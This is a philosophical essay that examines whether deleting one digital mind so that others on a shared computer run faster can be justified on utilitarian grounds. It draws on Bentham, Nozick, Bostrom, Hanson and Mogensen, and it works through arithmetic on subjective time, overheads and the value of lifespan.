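# Can Faster Computing for Many Minds Make Up for Deleting One?

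## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many minds run as programs on one computer, each using a share of its processing power. If the operator deletes one of them, the others can use its share to run a little faster. Deletion here means ending a mind and destroying every record from which anyone could restart it. The deleted mind loses everything it would have enjoyed, while each of the others gains a little. The question is whether the small gains together can make up for the large loss.

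Utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that judge an act by how much good it does for everyone it affects, offers an argument that they can. It takes five premises:

1. Satisfaction comes in amounts, which someone could in principle measure and compare across minds.
2. A mind that runs faster gets more satisfaction out of each hour.
3. A mind deleted without pain or warning loses its future satisfaction and nothing else.
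4. Gains and losses that fall to different minds may go into one sum.
5. The outcome with the larger sum is better, whoever gets the satisfaction.

If the survivors' gains are worth more than the deleted mind's future would have been, the premises imply that deleting it gives the better outcome. A utilitarian adds that the operator ought to bring about the better outcome. Someone could accept all five premises but reject this addition, holding that nobody may kill a mind to improve the total.

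Eight cases test different parts of the argument. Deleting one mind in a hundred shows what the sum comes to if all the premises are granted. Running the same mind at two speeds tests premise 2. Deleting a mind painlessly and without warning tests premise 3, and also premise 1, since the loss has to have a size. Two human cases test premise 4: an injured technician whose rescue would interrupt a broadcast for millions of viewers, and a great many headaches weighed against a life. Giving a mind's computing to one much happier mind tests premise 5. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, connect such minds with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being that gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Shutting down ninety-nine of a hundred identical simulations also tests premise 4. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical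 Copies*, doubts that an extra copy of the same mind adds much to the sum. Pausing or slowing a mind tests a different assumption, that the operator had to choose between deletion and doing nothing.

Every case assumes that the minds are conscious or have interests on some other basis. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) raises this possibility for some digital minds, but people dispute it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median probability of 90% that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, though the sample probably overrepresented people who already took digital minds seriously.

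### What the terms mean

Satisfaction is whatever makes a life go well for the one living it. Some philosophers take it to be pleasant experience, so that an hour spent enjoying music is an hour of satisfaction. Others take it to be fulfilled desire, which doesn't require feeling anything. A father who wants his daughter to be safe has what he wants if she is safe, even if he never finds out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this second meaning in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, where a desire that something be so counts as satisfied if and only if it is so.

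What is lost when a mind is deleted depends on what "satisfaction" means. If it means pleasant experience, the deleted mind loses the experiences it would have had. If it means fulfilled desire, deletion can also defeat plans the mind made long before, though some of its wishes may still come true after it is gone. The meaning also affects how much the surviving minds gain from faster computing. A faster mind plausibly has more experiences in an hour, but it is less obvious that more of its desires come true.

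Aggregation means adding up the gains and losses of different individuals. If ten people each gain an hour of some pleasure and one person loses nine hours of it, someone who aggregates calls the result an improvement of one hour. Total utilitarianism applies this without limit, so the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of satisfaction over all minds and all times. On this view, two minds with 60 units of satisfaction each are better than one mind with 100, and exactly as good as two minds with 110 and 10.

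An upload is a mind that began in a brain and now runs as a program on a computer. One example would be a pianist's mind running as software after her brain was scanned, with the memory of her last concert intact. The technology is hypothetical. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describes a procedure in which technicians would slice and scan a brain finely enough to map its neurons and their connections, combine the map with a theory of how each type of neuron computes, and run the result on a powerful computer. The minds in the deletion argument could be uploads or minds that began as programs.

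Clock time is time as measured outside the mind: the hour that passes on the office wall. Subjective time is the amount of experience a mind has run through. On the usual assumption the two stand in a simple relation,

subjective time = speed × clock time,

so that an upload at twice human speed gets through two subjective hours in one hour on the wall. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a more extreme example. At a thousand times human speed, one second outside is about 17 minutes inside, and the upload could finish the morning newspaper while a dropped mug was still falling. None of this concerns how long an hour feels. A bored person who thinks that an hour has dragged has still had only one subjective hour.

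### How duration entered the sum

*An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1789), gave the idea of a sum of satisfaction its classic form, which already contains premises 1, 4 and 5. For Bentham, the value of a pleasure, taken by itself, to the person who has it depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, he adds up the pleasures and pains it brings one person, including later ones that follow from the first, and strikes a balance. He then repeats this for everyone else affected and combines the balances. The number of people affected is a further factor, which he calls extent.

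Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the procedure before every decision. He thought people already reasoned roughly this way about property, since everyone agrees that an estate is worth more the longer its owner will hold it. But he noticed that intensity plays no part in such valuations, because it depends on what each owner will make of the land. This was an awkward admission, and the difficulty remains. The economist William Stanley Jevons used Bentham's list in *The theory of political economy* to treat pleasure and pain as magnitudes. Bostrom calls comparing the strengths of different people's desires a notorious challenge, then sets it aside to study time. The argument for deletion depends on solving this problem, or at least on making the minds so alike that it hardly arises.

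Bentham's chapter makes a longer pleasure worth more, but doesn't say how much more. Bostrom credits him with the exact rule that a pleasure lasting twice as long is twice as good, if intensity and everything else stay the same. The argument for deletion depends on this stronger version, because each survivor gets only a small fraction of extra experience and every fraction has to count in full.

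Henry Sidgwick, a late nineteenth-century utilitarian, kept intensity and duration but rejected nearness in time, except where a distant pleasure is also less certain. Anthony Skelton (2019) recounts in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* that Sidgwick thought it self-evident that a moment of consciousness does not matter more merely because it comes earlier or later. On this view, the pleasures the deleted mind would have had fifty years from now count as much as those it would have had tomorrow, and the same applies to the survivors' distant gains.

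The rule needs a separate argument for desires, because it is not clear why wanting something for longer should make getting it more valuable. Bostrom offers an example in which Alice and Bob come into existence, live for two hours and die, and long afterwards somebody has to paint a wall. Alice wanted it yellow the whole time, while Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. If duration did not matter, the three desires would count equally, and so no colour would be better than another. But Bob would be better off with both his wishes granted than with one, so blue or green leaves him half satisfied, while yellow satisfies Alice completely. Treating the colours as equal would therefore mean either counting Alice for less than Bob or giving Bob more to gain merely because he changed his mind. Bostrom then divides both lives into one-minute pieces and gives each piece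 the same weight, which yields 120 for yellow, 60 for blue and 60 for green.

Human brains all run at about the same speed, so people have about the same amount of experience in a minute, and clock time was enough to measure it. By the mid-1990s, writers on future technology were describing uploads that an operator could run faster or slower than human brains. Bostrom argues that subjective time is what counts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the same principle but say that they do not argue for it. If the principle holds, whoever divides a computer's processing power among uploads also decides how much life each one gets.

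### One life and many lives

Giving up satisfaction at one time to get more at another is ordinary prudence within a single life. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, mentions going to the dentist, dieting and saving for old age. Nobody thinks a student wrongs herself by putting up with a miserable year for the sake of several better ones. She also lives the better years, which compensate her for the bad one.

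John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning to society. They treat a society as if it were one person deciding how to spread satisfaction over a lifetime, and so merge many people into one. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons. Nozick argued more bluntly that no social entity exists that makes a sacrifice now for its own good later. There are only individuals, and using one of them for the others harms him and benefits them, when "his is the only life he has". The shared computer fits this description closely. The deleted mind will not be there to enjoy the extra speed, and the survivors do not form a larger mind that is better off overall.

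The complaint applies well to Bostrom's one-minute pieces, because the tally doesn't record whose minutes they are. In a variant of his case, Alice lives for two hours while 120 other people live one after another for a minute each, all wanting a wall painted different colours. Her desire counts as much as all of theirs combined. Bostrom answers that she gets no special weight for living longer. Her life simply contains more desiring, just as a long life takes more bread. A critic can agree that the wall should be yellow and still object to counting desire by the minute. The comparison with bread works only if a minute of one life can replace a minute of another, which Rawls and Nozick deny.

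Nozick concluded from this that no life can be morally outweighed by others, so nobody may sacrifice one person for the rest. He treated this prohibition as a side constraint, meaning a limit on what anyone may do, rather than as one more quantity to maximise. If he is right, the size of the survivors' gains does not matter. But a ban on every uncompensated sacrifice would go too far for Rawls, whose own theory asks well-off people to accept less for the sake of the worst-off without compensating them.

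A contributor to *Reading Nozick* (1981), a volume of essays on Nozick's book, replies that nobody needs the "silly idea" of a social entity to weigh one person's gain against another's. It is enough to believe, as most people do, that a benefit to ten people is better than the same benefit to one, and that a great benefit to one person is better than a slight benefit to another. This answers the objection about the social entity, but it doesn't show that deletion is justified. Each comparison changes only the number of people or the size of the benefit, whereas the operator has to weigh many small gains against one enormous loss. Someone could accept both comparisons and still reject that trade, as many people refuse to leave the technician in pain for the viewers' sake.

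Utilitarians also have an answer to the charge that they see people as mere containers for satisfaction. They can say that each mind's satisfaction is a distinct good, worth wanting for that mind's own sake. Suppose an operator can keep only one of two minds with equally good futures. On this view, the operator should feel pulled both ways, not indifferent as they would be about which of two identical coins to spend. If one future is better, the operator should keep that mind, but losing the other is still a loss and a reason for regret. Utilitarians can therefore value people separately and still let the interests of some outweigh those of others.

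This answer corrects the operator's attitude but doesn't change the decision. The operator regrets deleting the mind instead of being indifferent, but the mind still gets no compensation. Utilitarians reply that compensation was never required, since a rule against all uncompensated losses would let each person veto any plan that harmed them, even if it helped others more. That is easy to accept when the loss is a tax but much harder when it is the rest of a life, and a utilitarian has to maintain that the two losses differ only in size.

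## One mind in a hundred is deleted so that the others run faster

How much the survivors gain depends partly on arithmetic. The numbers in this example and the variations that follow are illustrative. A computer produces 100 subjective years of experience per clock year and will stop for good after 50 clock years. One hundred minds share it equally, so each runs at human speed. If the operator deletes nobody, each mind gets 50 subjective years, for a total of 5,000.

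Suppose the operator deletes one mind at the start. The other 99 share the whole machine, and each runs at 100/99 of its old speed, about one per cent faster. In 50 clock years, each gets 50.505 subjective years, roughly six months more than before. The 99 gains add up to 50 years, exactly the amount the deleted mind would have had.

The same thing happens with other numbers. Write C for the subjective years the computer produces per clock year, N for the number of minds and T for the clock years it will run. Each mind gets CT/N subjective years. After one deletion each survivor gains

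CT/(N − 1) − CT/N = CT/(N(N − 1)),

and the N − 1 survivors together gain CT/N, which is the deleted mind's whole share. The machine produces CT subjective years however many minds divide them. With a million minds on a machine ten thousand times as powerful, each survivor would gain only 26 minutes, but the sum would still come to 50 years.

If speed rises in proportion to computing, and every subjective year is equally good, deleting one mind doesn't change total satisfaction. A total utilitarian should then be indifferent to the deletion, and so has no reason to delete anyone. But the operator could also delete a second mind on the same terms, then a third, without ever changing the total, until only one mind was left, running at 100 times human speed and living for 5,000 subjective years.

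*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits there will be by 2050, and distinguishes the number of individuals from the amount of cognitive work they do. Deleting one mind and speeding up the others reduces the number of individuals from 100 to 99 but leaves the amount of work unchanged. When every year is equally good, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the amount of work rather than the number of individuals.

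### Five changes to the assumptions

The exact balance depends on several assumptions, which the table varies one at a time. One unit of satisfaction is a subjective year of ordinary quality.

| Change to the central case | The 99 survivors gain | The deleted mind loses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The deleted mind enjoys each year half as much | 50 | 25 | +25 |
| Every mind has a fixed running cost of 0.05 units of computing | 50 | 47.5 | +2.5 |
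| Speed rises as the 0.9 power of a mind's share | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Every mind lives for 50 subjective years at any speed | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| A year added to the end of a life is worth 0.8 of an earlier year | 40 | 50 | −10 |

The total rises by a large amount only if the deleted mind is less happy than the others. If it gets half as much out of a year as they do, deleting it removes 50 years worth 25 units, and spreading those years over the survivors adds 50 units. If it enjoys life twice as much as the others, deleting it removes 100 units and adds 50. The total therefore goes up whenever the operator deletes a mind whose years are worse than the survivors' average, even if that mind has a good life and wants to keep it.

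This makes the break-even result less reassuring than it looks. Unless all the minds on a machine are equally happy, at least one is below the average of the rest, and deleting it raises the total. Another mind is then below average, and the deletions continue until only the happiest mind is left, which is close to Nozick's utility monster. An operator who ranks two minds in the wrong order will delete the happier one and lower the total.

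### Running costs and the price of speed

Each mind may also need a fixed amount of computing, whatever its speed. If this overhead is 0.05 units per mind, and one more unit runs a mind at human speed, a hundred minds use 5 of the machine's 100 units on overhead. They run at 0.95 of human speed and get 47.5 subjective years each, or 4,750 in total. Deleting one mind would cut the overhead to 4.95 units and raise the total to 4,752.5 years. Deleting all but one would raise it to 4,997.5, a gain of 247.5 years for 99 deletions.

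The obvious fixed cost is memory. Grace (2015) explains the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An upload that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing, but about the same memory to store its brain. Slowing an upload down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at a ten-billionth of human speed.

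At human speed, memory would add only about a ten-billionth to the cost of computing. If that figure replaces 0.05, deleting one mind in a hundred gains about a sixth of a second of life, shared among the other 99. At the end of Hanson's range most favorable to deletion, a millionth of human speed, the gain is less than half an hour. These estimates are rough and assume that the prices of memory and computing keep falling together, but an overhead of 0.05 would have to come from something much more expensive than memory.

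Some minds might not have separate overheads. Shiller points out that one AI model on one cluster of chips might provide conversations for a hundred virtual friends. If each friend counts as a mind, these minds share one stored model, so deleting one mind frees few of the resources used to store the model.

Deletion lowers the total years lived if extra computing brings diminishing returns in speed. If a mind's speed rises as the 0.9 power of its share, one per cent more computing gives only about 0.9 per cent more speed. Each survivor gains 0.454 years, the 99 together gain 45, and the total falls by 5. Returns could diminish in this way because some of a mind's steps have to wait for earlier ones. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* contrasts two calculations. Many processors can add up a long list of numbers quickly by splitting it into pairs, but they cannot split up the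 calculation of how three bodies orbit one another, because each position depends on the one before. Computer scientists call the resulting limit on speed Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a mind's running time went on steps that cannot be split, deleting one mind in a hundred would again lower the total by about 5 years.

With diminishing returns alone, adding minds raises the total. Two hundred minds on the same machine would get 5,359 subjective years between them, against 5,000 for a hundred. When the fixed overhead is included too, the total is highest at a certain population, which is 200 with these numbers, and deletion can raise the total only when there are more minds than that. Deleting one mind out of a hundred lowers the total by about 2.5 years, because the machine already has too few minds.

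An operator could also use the freed computing to make the survivors larger instead of faster. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers how welfare might grow with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the computing a mind needs, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size turned out to produce the most welfare for the computing they use. There is an engineering reason to expect an exact balance between one fast mind and several slow ones, though that might look equally suspicious.

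In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of uploads (which he calls "ems"), Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. This is because a brain does many slow things at once, so doubling the processors lets each one simulate half as many neurons, twice as fast. In the chapter *Scales*, he calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed. Signals travel along human nerve fibres at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second, and through circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those switching cycles, the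 upload would run about a million times faster than a brain. Expensive energy and cooling would lower that figure.

Shulman and Bostrom also think that gains from more hardware are close to linear at low speeds, and they add that each further increase in speed takes more hardware as speeds approach the limits of the technology. If that is right, minds at human speed are well within the range where speed rises in proportion to hardware, and so would be the last survivor of 99 deletions, running at 100 times human speed. The loss of 5 years applies to a different population, whose members already run close to the maximum speed.

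Computers are still far slower than physics allows. Sandberg cites a calculation that a one-kilogram computer filling one litre could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, though its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. In ordinary matter, more than about 10¹⁵ changes of state per second would take enough energy to break chemical bonds. Present computers switch about a hundred thousand times more slowly than that. Distance is a tighter limit. Light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond, so a very fast computer has to be very small, and a large mind spread over many machines would reach this limit at a lower speed.

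If a mind's speed is proportional to the computing power it gets, one per cent more hardware would give all 100 minds about the same extra speed that deleting one gives the other 99. Shiller expects there to be enough computing power for most of the digital minds people want, so few operators may have to delete a mind to get the extra one per cent.

### Faster and more

In the central case the survivors both run faster and get more life, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose instead that each mind's life lasts 50 subjective years at any speed, perhaps because its design makes it age. After the deletion, the survivors live the same lives as before but finish them in 49.5 clock years instead of 50. The machine then stands idle for six months, during which it could have produced 50 subjective years, the same amount of life that the operator deleted.

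Speed adds satisfaction in the central case only because the machine stops after 50 clock years. Without a deadline, a survivor running one per cent faster only reaches its hundredth birthday about a year sooner by the clock. Sidgwick held that an experience is worth no more for coming earlier, and on that view the extra speed adds no value. The same distinction between having a deadline and not having one appears throughout Sandberg's list of ways in which speed can be valuable. A faster factory makes more goods in a given period, which matters if the period is short. A faster diagnosis helps because it comes before the disease turns serious. In both examples, something outside the process sets a time limit.

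A limited supply of energy can look like a deadline, but with limited energy the survivors' gain doesn't come from running faster. Suppose the machine has no end date and a battery good for 5,000 subjective years in total. If the operator deletes one mind, the others share its energy and each gets 50.505 years, even if they run at a tenth of human speed. Their gain is the same as in the central case.

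Hanson's uploads face limits in both subjective time and clock time. He expects them to become less adaptable as they accumulate experience, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger uploads and have to retire. Running faster makes them retire sooner in clock time. Retired uploads can run very slowly and cheaply, but they risk their civilisation collapsing. Because a collapse happens in clock time, a retired upload that ran faster would experience more life before it.

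Sandberg describes another limit that depends on experience. Any system that learns from the world changes as it learns, and he suggests that it has a "change budget", the amount it can change before it stops being the same system in the ways that matter. The budget is measured in change rather than clock time, so a faster mind uses it up sooner. If a mind's life ends, in the sense that matters to it, when the budget runs out, extra speed gives the survivors no more life.

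Often the machine has no fixed shutdown date but could fail at any time. Suppose that each life lasts at most 50 subjective years and that the machine has a constant chance of failing, with an average lifetime of 50 clock years. A mind at human speed can then expect 31.6 subjective years. Running one per cent faster adds about 0.13 of a year, because the mind gets through slightly more of its life before the machine is likely to fail. The 99 survivors together gain about 13 expected years, while the deleted mind loses 31.6. The extra speed therefore makes up for about two-fifths of the loss, whereas it would make up for all of it under a fixed deadline and none of it if nothing could cut a life short.

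Speeding up minds also raises moral problems that this arithmetic leaves out. Sandberg worries about inequality between fast and slow agents, and about processes that run too quickly for anyone to oversee. A one per cent difference would hardly matter for either, and the 99 survivors would still run at the same speed as one another. After 90 deletions, though, the remaining ten minds would run at ten times human speed. If a human supervisor took an hour to consider a complaint, the wait would be ten hours for them.

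He also warns that quick decisions can close off options for good, when people who waited might know more. Deletion is an extreme case. In the central case, waiting loses no subjective time, since the machine produces 100 subjective years per clock year with or without the hundredth mind. With a fixed overhead of 0.05 units, a year's delay loses the minds about 18 subjective days in total. An operator with any doubt about the hundredth mind's happiness could easily justify that delay.

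### Fewer longer lives or more shorter ones

Deleting one mind exchanges a hundred lives of 50 years for 99 slightly longer ones. The central case treats the years as interchangeable, but an extra year may be worth less to a mind that will already have a long life. If each year added to the end of a survivor's life is worth 0.8 of an ordinary year, the survivors' 50 extra years are worth 40 ordinary years, and the deletion loses the equivalent of 10. In general, exchanging one life for longer lives raises the total only if the years added to the survivors' lives are better, on average, than the years the deleted mind had left.

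Lewis argues in *How much life does a man need?* that extra years do decline in value. People tend to do what matters most to them first and less valuable things in later decades. They also tend to prefer ten more years for certain to a 50% chance of twenty. This preference is weaker evidence, because it may show only that people dislike gambling with their lives, and Lewis allows that irrational biases may play a part.

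Prioritarianism gives a separate reason to prefer the hundred lives. It is the view that a gain of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Lewis applies it to whole lives, so that extra years matter less for someone who gets many years anyway, even if that person enjoys them just as much. He writes the value of an outcome as

V = G(f₁) + G(f₂) + … + G(f_N),

where f₁ is the first person's lifetime welfare and G is a function that always rises but flattens out. Take the square root as an example of G, and count each subjective year as one unit of welfare. A hundred new minds with 50 years each give a value of 707.1, and 99 with 50.505 years give 703.6. The survivors' gains make up only half of the value that the deleted mind's life would have added.

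Lewis uses this reasoning against extending human life. Physics limits how much life the universe can support, so if one person lives for 700 years, nine others who might have lived for 70 years each will never exist. He asks the reader to imagine ten people who do not know which of them will be born first, and thinks they would all choose a guaranteed 70 years over a one-in-ten chance of 700. Many people reject the comparison because nine of the ten are merely possible people, with no claim to be born. The hundredth mind on the shared computer already exists, so its claim does not depend on whether possible people have one.

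Lewis quotes the philosopher John Broome, who observes that people normally prefer continuing a life to replacing it. They would save a baby even if its parents would have another after its death. Broome is less sure that people would rather give a hundred-year-old another hundred years than have a new person live for a hundred. Both points support keeping the hundredth mind, because it is an existing life that the operator could continue, and the other minds would gain only a few extra months at the end of lives that are already long.

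The preference for more lives is hard to limit. On this view, two lives of 40 years are better than one of 80, four of 20 are better still, and so on down to lives of a microsecond. Lewis calls this "Logan's sprint" and treats it as an objection to answer. *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion*, an online essay, reaches a similar result by a different argument. It first compares Alice living happily for 80 years with Alice and Bob both living equally happily for 79. The second option seems better, and three lives of 78 years seem better still. Repeating such steps leads to a crowd of people who live for a minute each.

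Adding up years justifies only part of that chain. If every step takes one year from each life and adds one person, the total rises from 80 years to 1,640, when 40 people live for 41 years each. It then falls back to Alice's original 80 years, when 80 people live for one year each. Someone who thinks every step is an improvement must value the number of people as well as the amount of life. On the shared computer, the total is always 5,000 years, whether one mind gets them all or 2.6 billion minds live for a minute each. If every minute is equally good, these outcomes are equally good under total utilitarianism.

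The essay illustrates this point with a mind called the "FrankenWorm", which simulates one minute of Alice, then one of Bob, then one of Charlie, and never returns to anyone. It seems to matter less than an ordinary person, though it contains just as many happy minutes. If so, a life is good partly because its moments belong together, which a simple sum of moments leaves out. This is a reason to prefer lives of 50 years to lives of a minute, but it does little to support deletion, because a life of 50.505 years holds together no better than one of 50.

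Lewis's answer to Logan's sprint is that the early years of a life are partly an investment. Childhood prepares people for love, parenthood and art, which he thinks are worth far more than anything available to a small child. Ending lives early would mean repeating childhood without reaching the things it prepares people for. So a year becomes more valuable as a person grows up, and less valuable later. His own choices between options with the same expected number of years fit this pattern. He might choose a one-in-three chance of living to 60 over a certain 20 years, but he would choose a certain 60 years over a three-in-four chance of living to 80.

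This answer is much weaker for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that an operator can immediately replace a deleted mind with a copy of a mature one, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby. If new minds don't need a childhood, very short lives lose their main disadvantage. Hanson expects most uploads to be temporary copies, many made for a task that takes a subjective hour and ended afterward. He thinks the uploads themselves would see being ended as forgetting part of their lives rather than dying, which would make such copies a poor example of many short lives.

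If each copy does count as a separate life, rapid turnover has further drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young while able to live long may be a large deprivation, or unfair when others get their full span, and could give such minds an especially strong claim to more resources. They add that if death is bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts off, shorter lives mean more of that harm for every year lived. This would be a reason to create 99 minds instead of 100 from the start, but not to delete the hundredth once it exists, because all the minds die when the machine stops and deletion only makes one of them die 50 years sooner.

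## The same mind is run at two speeds: does faster computing produce more satisfaction?

In the central case, each survivor gains about six months of experience but no extra clock time. The calculation counts those six months as ordinary months of life, but someone who measures pleasure by clock time would count them as nothing.

An operator starts the pianist's upload from a stored copy and lets her play a virtual piano for an hour. The operator then restores the same copy and runs it at double speed, so the same session takes half an hour. Both runs go through the same steps, with the same music and enjoyment. The disagreement is over whether the faster run contains half as much pleasure, as measured by clock time, or the same amount, as measured by subjective time. The faster run also leaves half an hour in which she could play as much again.

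Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle of the subjective rate of time without defending it. The principle is that whenever the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. The argument for it comes from Bostrom's paper on desires.

### Suspended, slow and fast uploads

Bostrom begins with a suspended upload. The computer has halted but keeps the state of the mind in memory, ready to continue. Suppose the upload wanted something when it was suspended. If a desire's weight depended on how long it lasted in clock time, this desire would gain weight with every year in storage, and an upload could outweigh everyone else by arranging a long enough suspension. Bostrom thinks this is plainly wrong, so time in storage must add no weight.

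He makes the same point without computers. A man who wants to be king falls into a dreamless sleep for many thousands of years. In clock time, he has now wanted the throne for so long that his wish might outweigh everyone else's wish not to have him as ruler. But he had no new thoughts or wishes while he slept, and nothing else happened to strengthen his claim.

The argument then moves from suspension to speed. A computer works in cycles, and Bostrom says that a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every cycle. For example, a computer that could run an upload at twice human speed, but pauses after each cycle for as long as the cycle took, completes as many cycles per hour as one that runs the upload steadily at human speed. If the pauses add nothing and only the cycles count, then removing the pauses makes the upload's desires gain weight twice as fast, because it gets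 through twice as many cycles per hour.

Bostrom distinguishes subjective time from both the number of thoughts a mind has and how long an interval seemed. Someone on amphetamine may have more thoughts per hour only because she spends less subjective time on each. Someone who meditates on a single unchanging idea for an hour still experiences an hour of subjective time, because her brain has to keep working to hold the idea in mind.

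Processor speed is therefore a good guide to how much satisfaction a mind gets when the same program runs on a faster machine. It is much less reliable for comparing minds that run different programs, since one program might need more cycles than the other to produce the same experience.

The step from suspended uploads to slow ones is the easiest to doubt. It's easy to agree that suspension adds nothing, because a suspended mind is unconscious, but it's less obvious that a slow mind is unconscious for part of every second. If a drug slowed every process in a living brain by half, the brain would never stop between steps, so it wouldn't be a fast brain that keeps pausing. The same might be true of a slow upload, if its experience continues from one cycle to the next.

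### From equal people to equal minutes

Bostrom counts Alice's and Bob's wishes for the wall by the minute, and he calls each one-minute piece of a person's subjective time a "point-individual". He also needs a reason to count desires this way.

Behind this count is a principle about people, which he calls EQUAL: the welfare of people who are alike in every ethically relevant way deserves equal weight. He then proposes P-EQUAL, which says the same about point-individuals. It follows that a desire's weight is proportional to its subjective duration, other things equal. He writes the value of fulfilling a desire as

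DSV(P) = Σ R(Pᵢ),

where P is the thing desired, such as the wall's being yellow, and the sum runs over all point-individuals. R(Pᵢ) is the weight of one point-individual's desire for P, which depends on how strong the desire is and perhaps on how well informed. If every minute of desire has a weight of 1, this gives the earlier totals of 120 for yellow and 60 each for blue and green. Add two more people with Bob's wishes and blue and green rise to 180 each (Bostrom's figure of 160 is a slip), so yellow loses.

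Counting desires instead of minutes would give stranger results. If Bob's favourite colour drifted smoothly from blue to green, he would have infinitely many slightly different desires, and would count for more than a thousand people like Alice.

P-EQUAL does not follow from EQUAL. The two agree about Alice and Bob only because both live for two hours. They can disagree in the variant where 120 people live for a minute each and want 120 other colours. Suppose each person has one unit of weight to spread over a whole life. Every colour, including yellow, then gets one unit, so the painter may choose any of them. Bostrom mentions such a rule in a note, where a desire's weight is divided by the length of the person's life, but he doesn't develop it. He finds the tie counterintuitive, because yellow fulfils a desire for two hours and any other colour does so for only a minute. That is a good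 reason for someone who already weights desires by the minute, but someone who gives each life equal weight can reply that any of the colours gives one person everything they wanted.

The choice of rule affects how much the survivors' extra experience counts. If every life has the same total weight, giving a survivor one per cent more experience makes each moment of it count for less, and faster computing adds nothing to the sum.

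Under P-EQUAL, running a mind faster gives its desires more weight, which is different from giving it more satisfaction. If Alice runs at twice human speed for her two hours, yellow gets 240 units. The sleeping man could not strengthen his claim to the throne by waiting, but he could by running a million times faster while he wants it. If nobody crowns him, the extra speed only gives more weight to a desire that goes unsatisfied.

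The wall example also depends on the assumption that people can benefit from a satisfied desire without knowing it is satisfied, since Alice and Bob never learn the wall's colour. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester asks whether people have to know that a desire is satisfied to benefit from it. If they do, a faster mind gains nothing from a satisfied desire unless it finds out.

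### Why a pain that feels longer might be no worse

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that nobody has yet explained why the felt length of an experience should matter in itself. He mostly discusses pain but expects his conclusions to hold for pleasure too.

Mogensen first separates how long people think a pain lasted from how long it felt. Someone who has six minutes of pain and believes it was five is no better off. Psychologists have found that people's sense of time dragging or flying is at most weakly related to their estimates of how long something took, so the feeling seems to be more than an estimate. He considers two theories of what this feeling is.

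The cognitivist theory, which Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend, says that people sense how quickly events pass compared with their own thoughts, so when thoughts speed up in an emergency, the world seems to slow down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds.

Mogensen finds this plausible as an explanation of the feeling, but he sees no reason why it should make a pain worse. A burn is no worse merely because memories and plans race through the sufferer's mind. Racing thoughts might make her dwell on the burn and feel it more intensely, but then the greater intensity makes it worse. It is also hard to use the theory to compare very different minds, because there may be no common unit for an amount of thought. Mogensen likens this to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire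 than water through a pipe.

Carla Merino-Rajme's quantum theory treats experience as a series of frames, like those in a film. On this theory, the more frames an event takes up, the longer it feels. There is some evidence for frames. People looking at a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film when they turn just short of a full rotation between frames.

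Mogensen disagrees that more frames of pain must be worse. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it would have no ordinary number of frames. If each unbroken stretch of its consciousness counted as a single frame, judging pain by the number of frames would imply that eight hours of continuous pain is no worse for it than one second.

He then looks for another reason the number of frames might matter. With faster frames, a mind could feel peaks in a pain that slower frames would average out. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. A mind that feels each peak suffers an average badness of 34, while a mind that feels only the average intensity of 5 suffers 25. But faster frames would make no difference to a steady pain.

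Another possibility is that frames are short bursts of experience with unconscious gaps between them. If each burst keeps its length while the gaps shrink, faster frames fill more of every second with pain. The increase has a limit. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap y milliseconds, speeding up the frames can multiply the pain by at most

1 + y/x,

because at that point no gaps remain. If bursts and gaps are equally long at human speed, extra speed can at most double the experience in a clock year. The last survivor of 99 deletions would then have at most 100 years' worth of pleasure, although the machine could have given a hundred minds 5,000 years between them. Mogensen adds that this explanation doesn't support felt duration anyway. It makes the pain worse by filling more clock time with it.

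Felt time would also be an odd measure of a pleasure's worth. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, Merino-Rajme tries to explain why time flies for people absorbed in music. If the felt length of a pleasure determined its worth, absorption would make listening to music worth less. Bostrom also rejects this measure. He thinks time that seems to fly should count in full, so he can accept much of what Mogensen concludes about felt duration.

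### One second of pain and two

Mogensen also answers a thought experiment that supports Bostrom's measure more directly. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. People later use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds, with one simulation taking less than an hour and another taking decades. Each simulation produces a person who has exactly Simone's experiences and cannot tell how fast she is running. Many readers conclude that all the lives contain equally good experience, and that its value therefore cannot depend on clock time.

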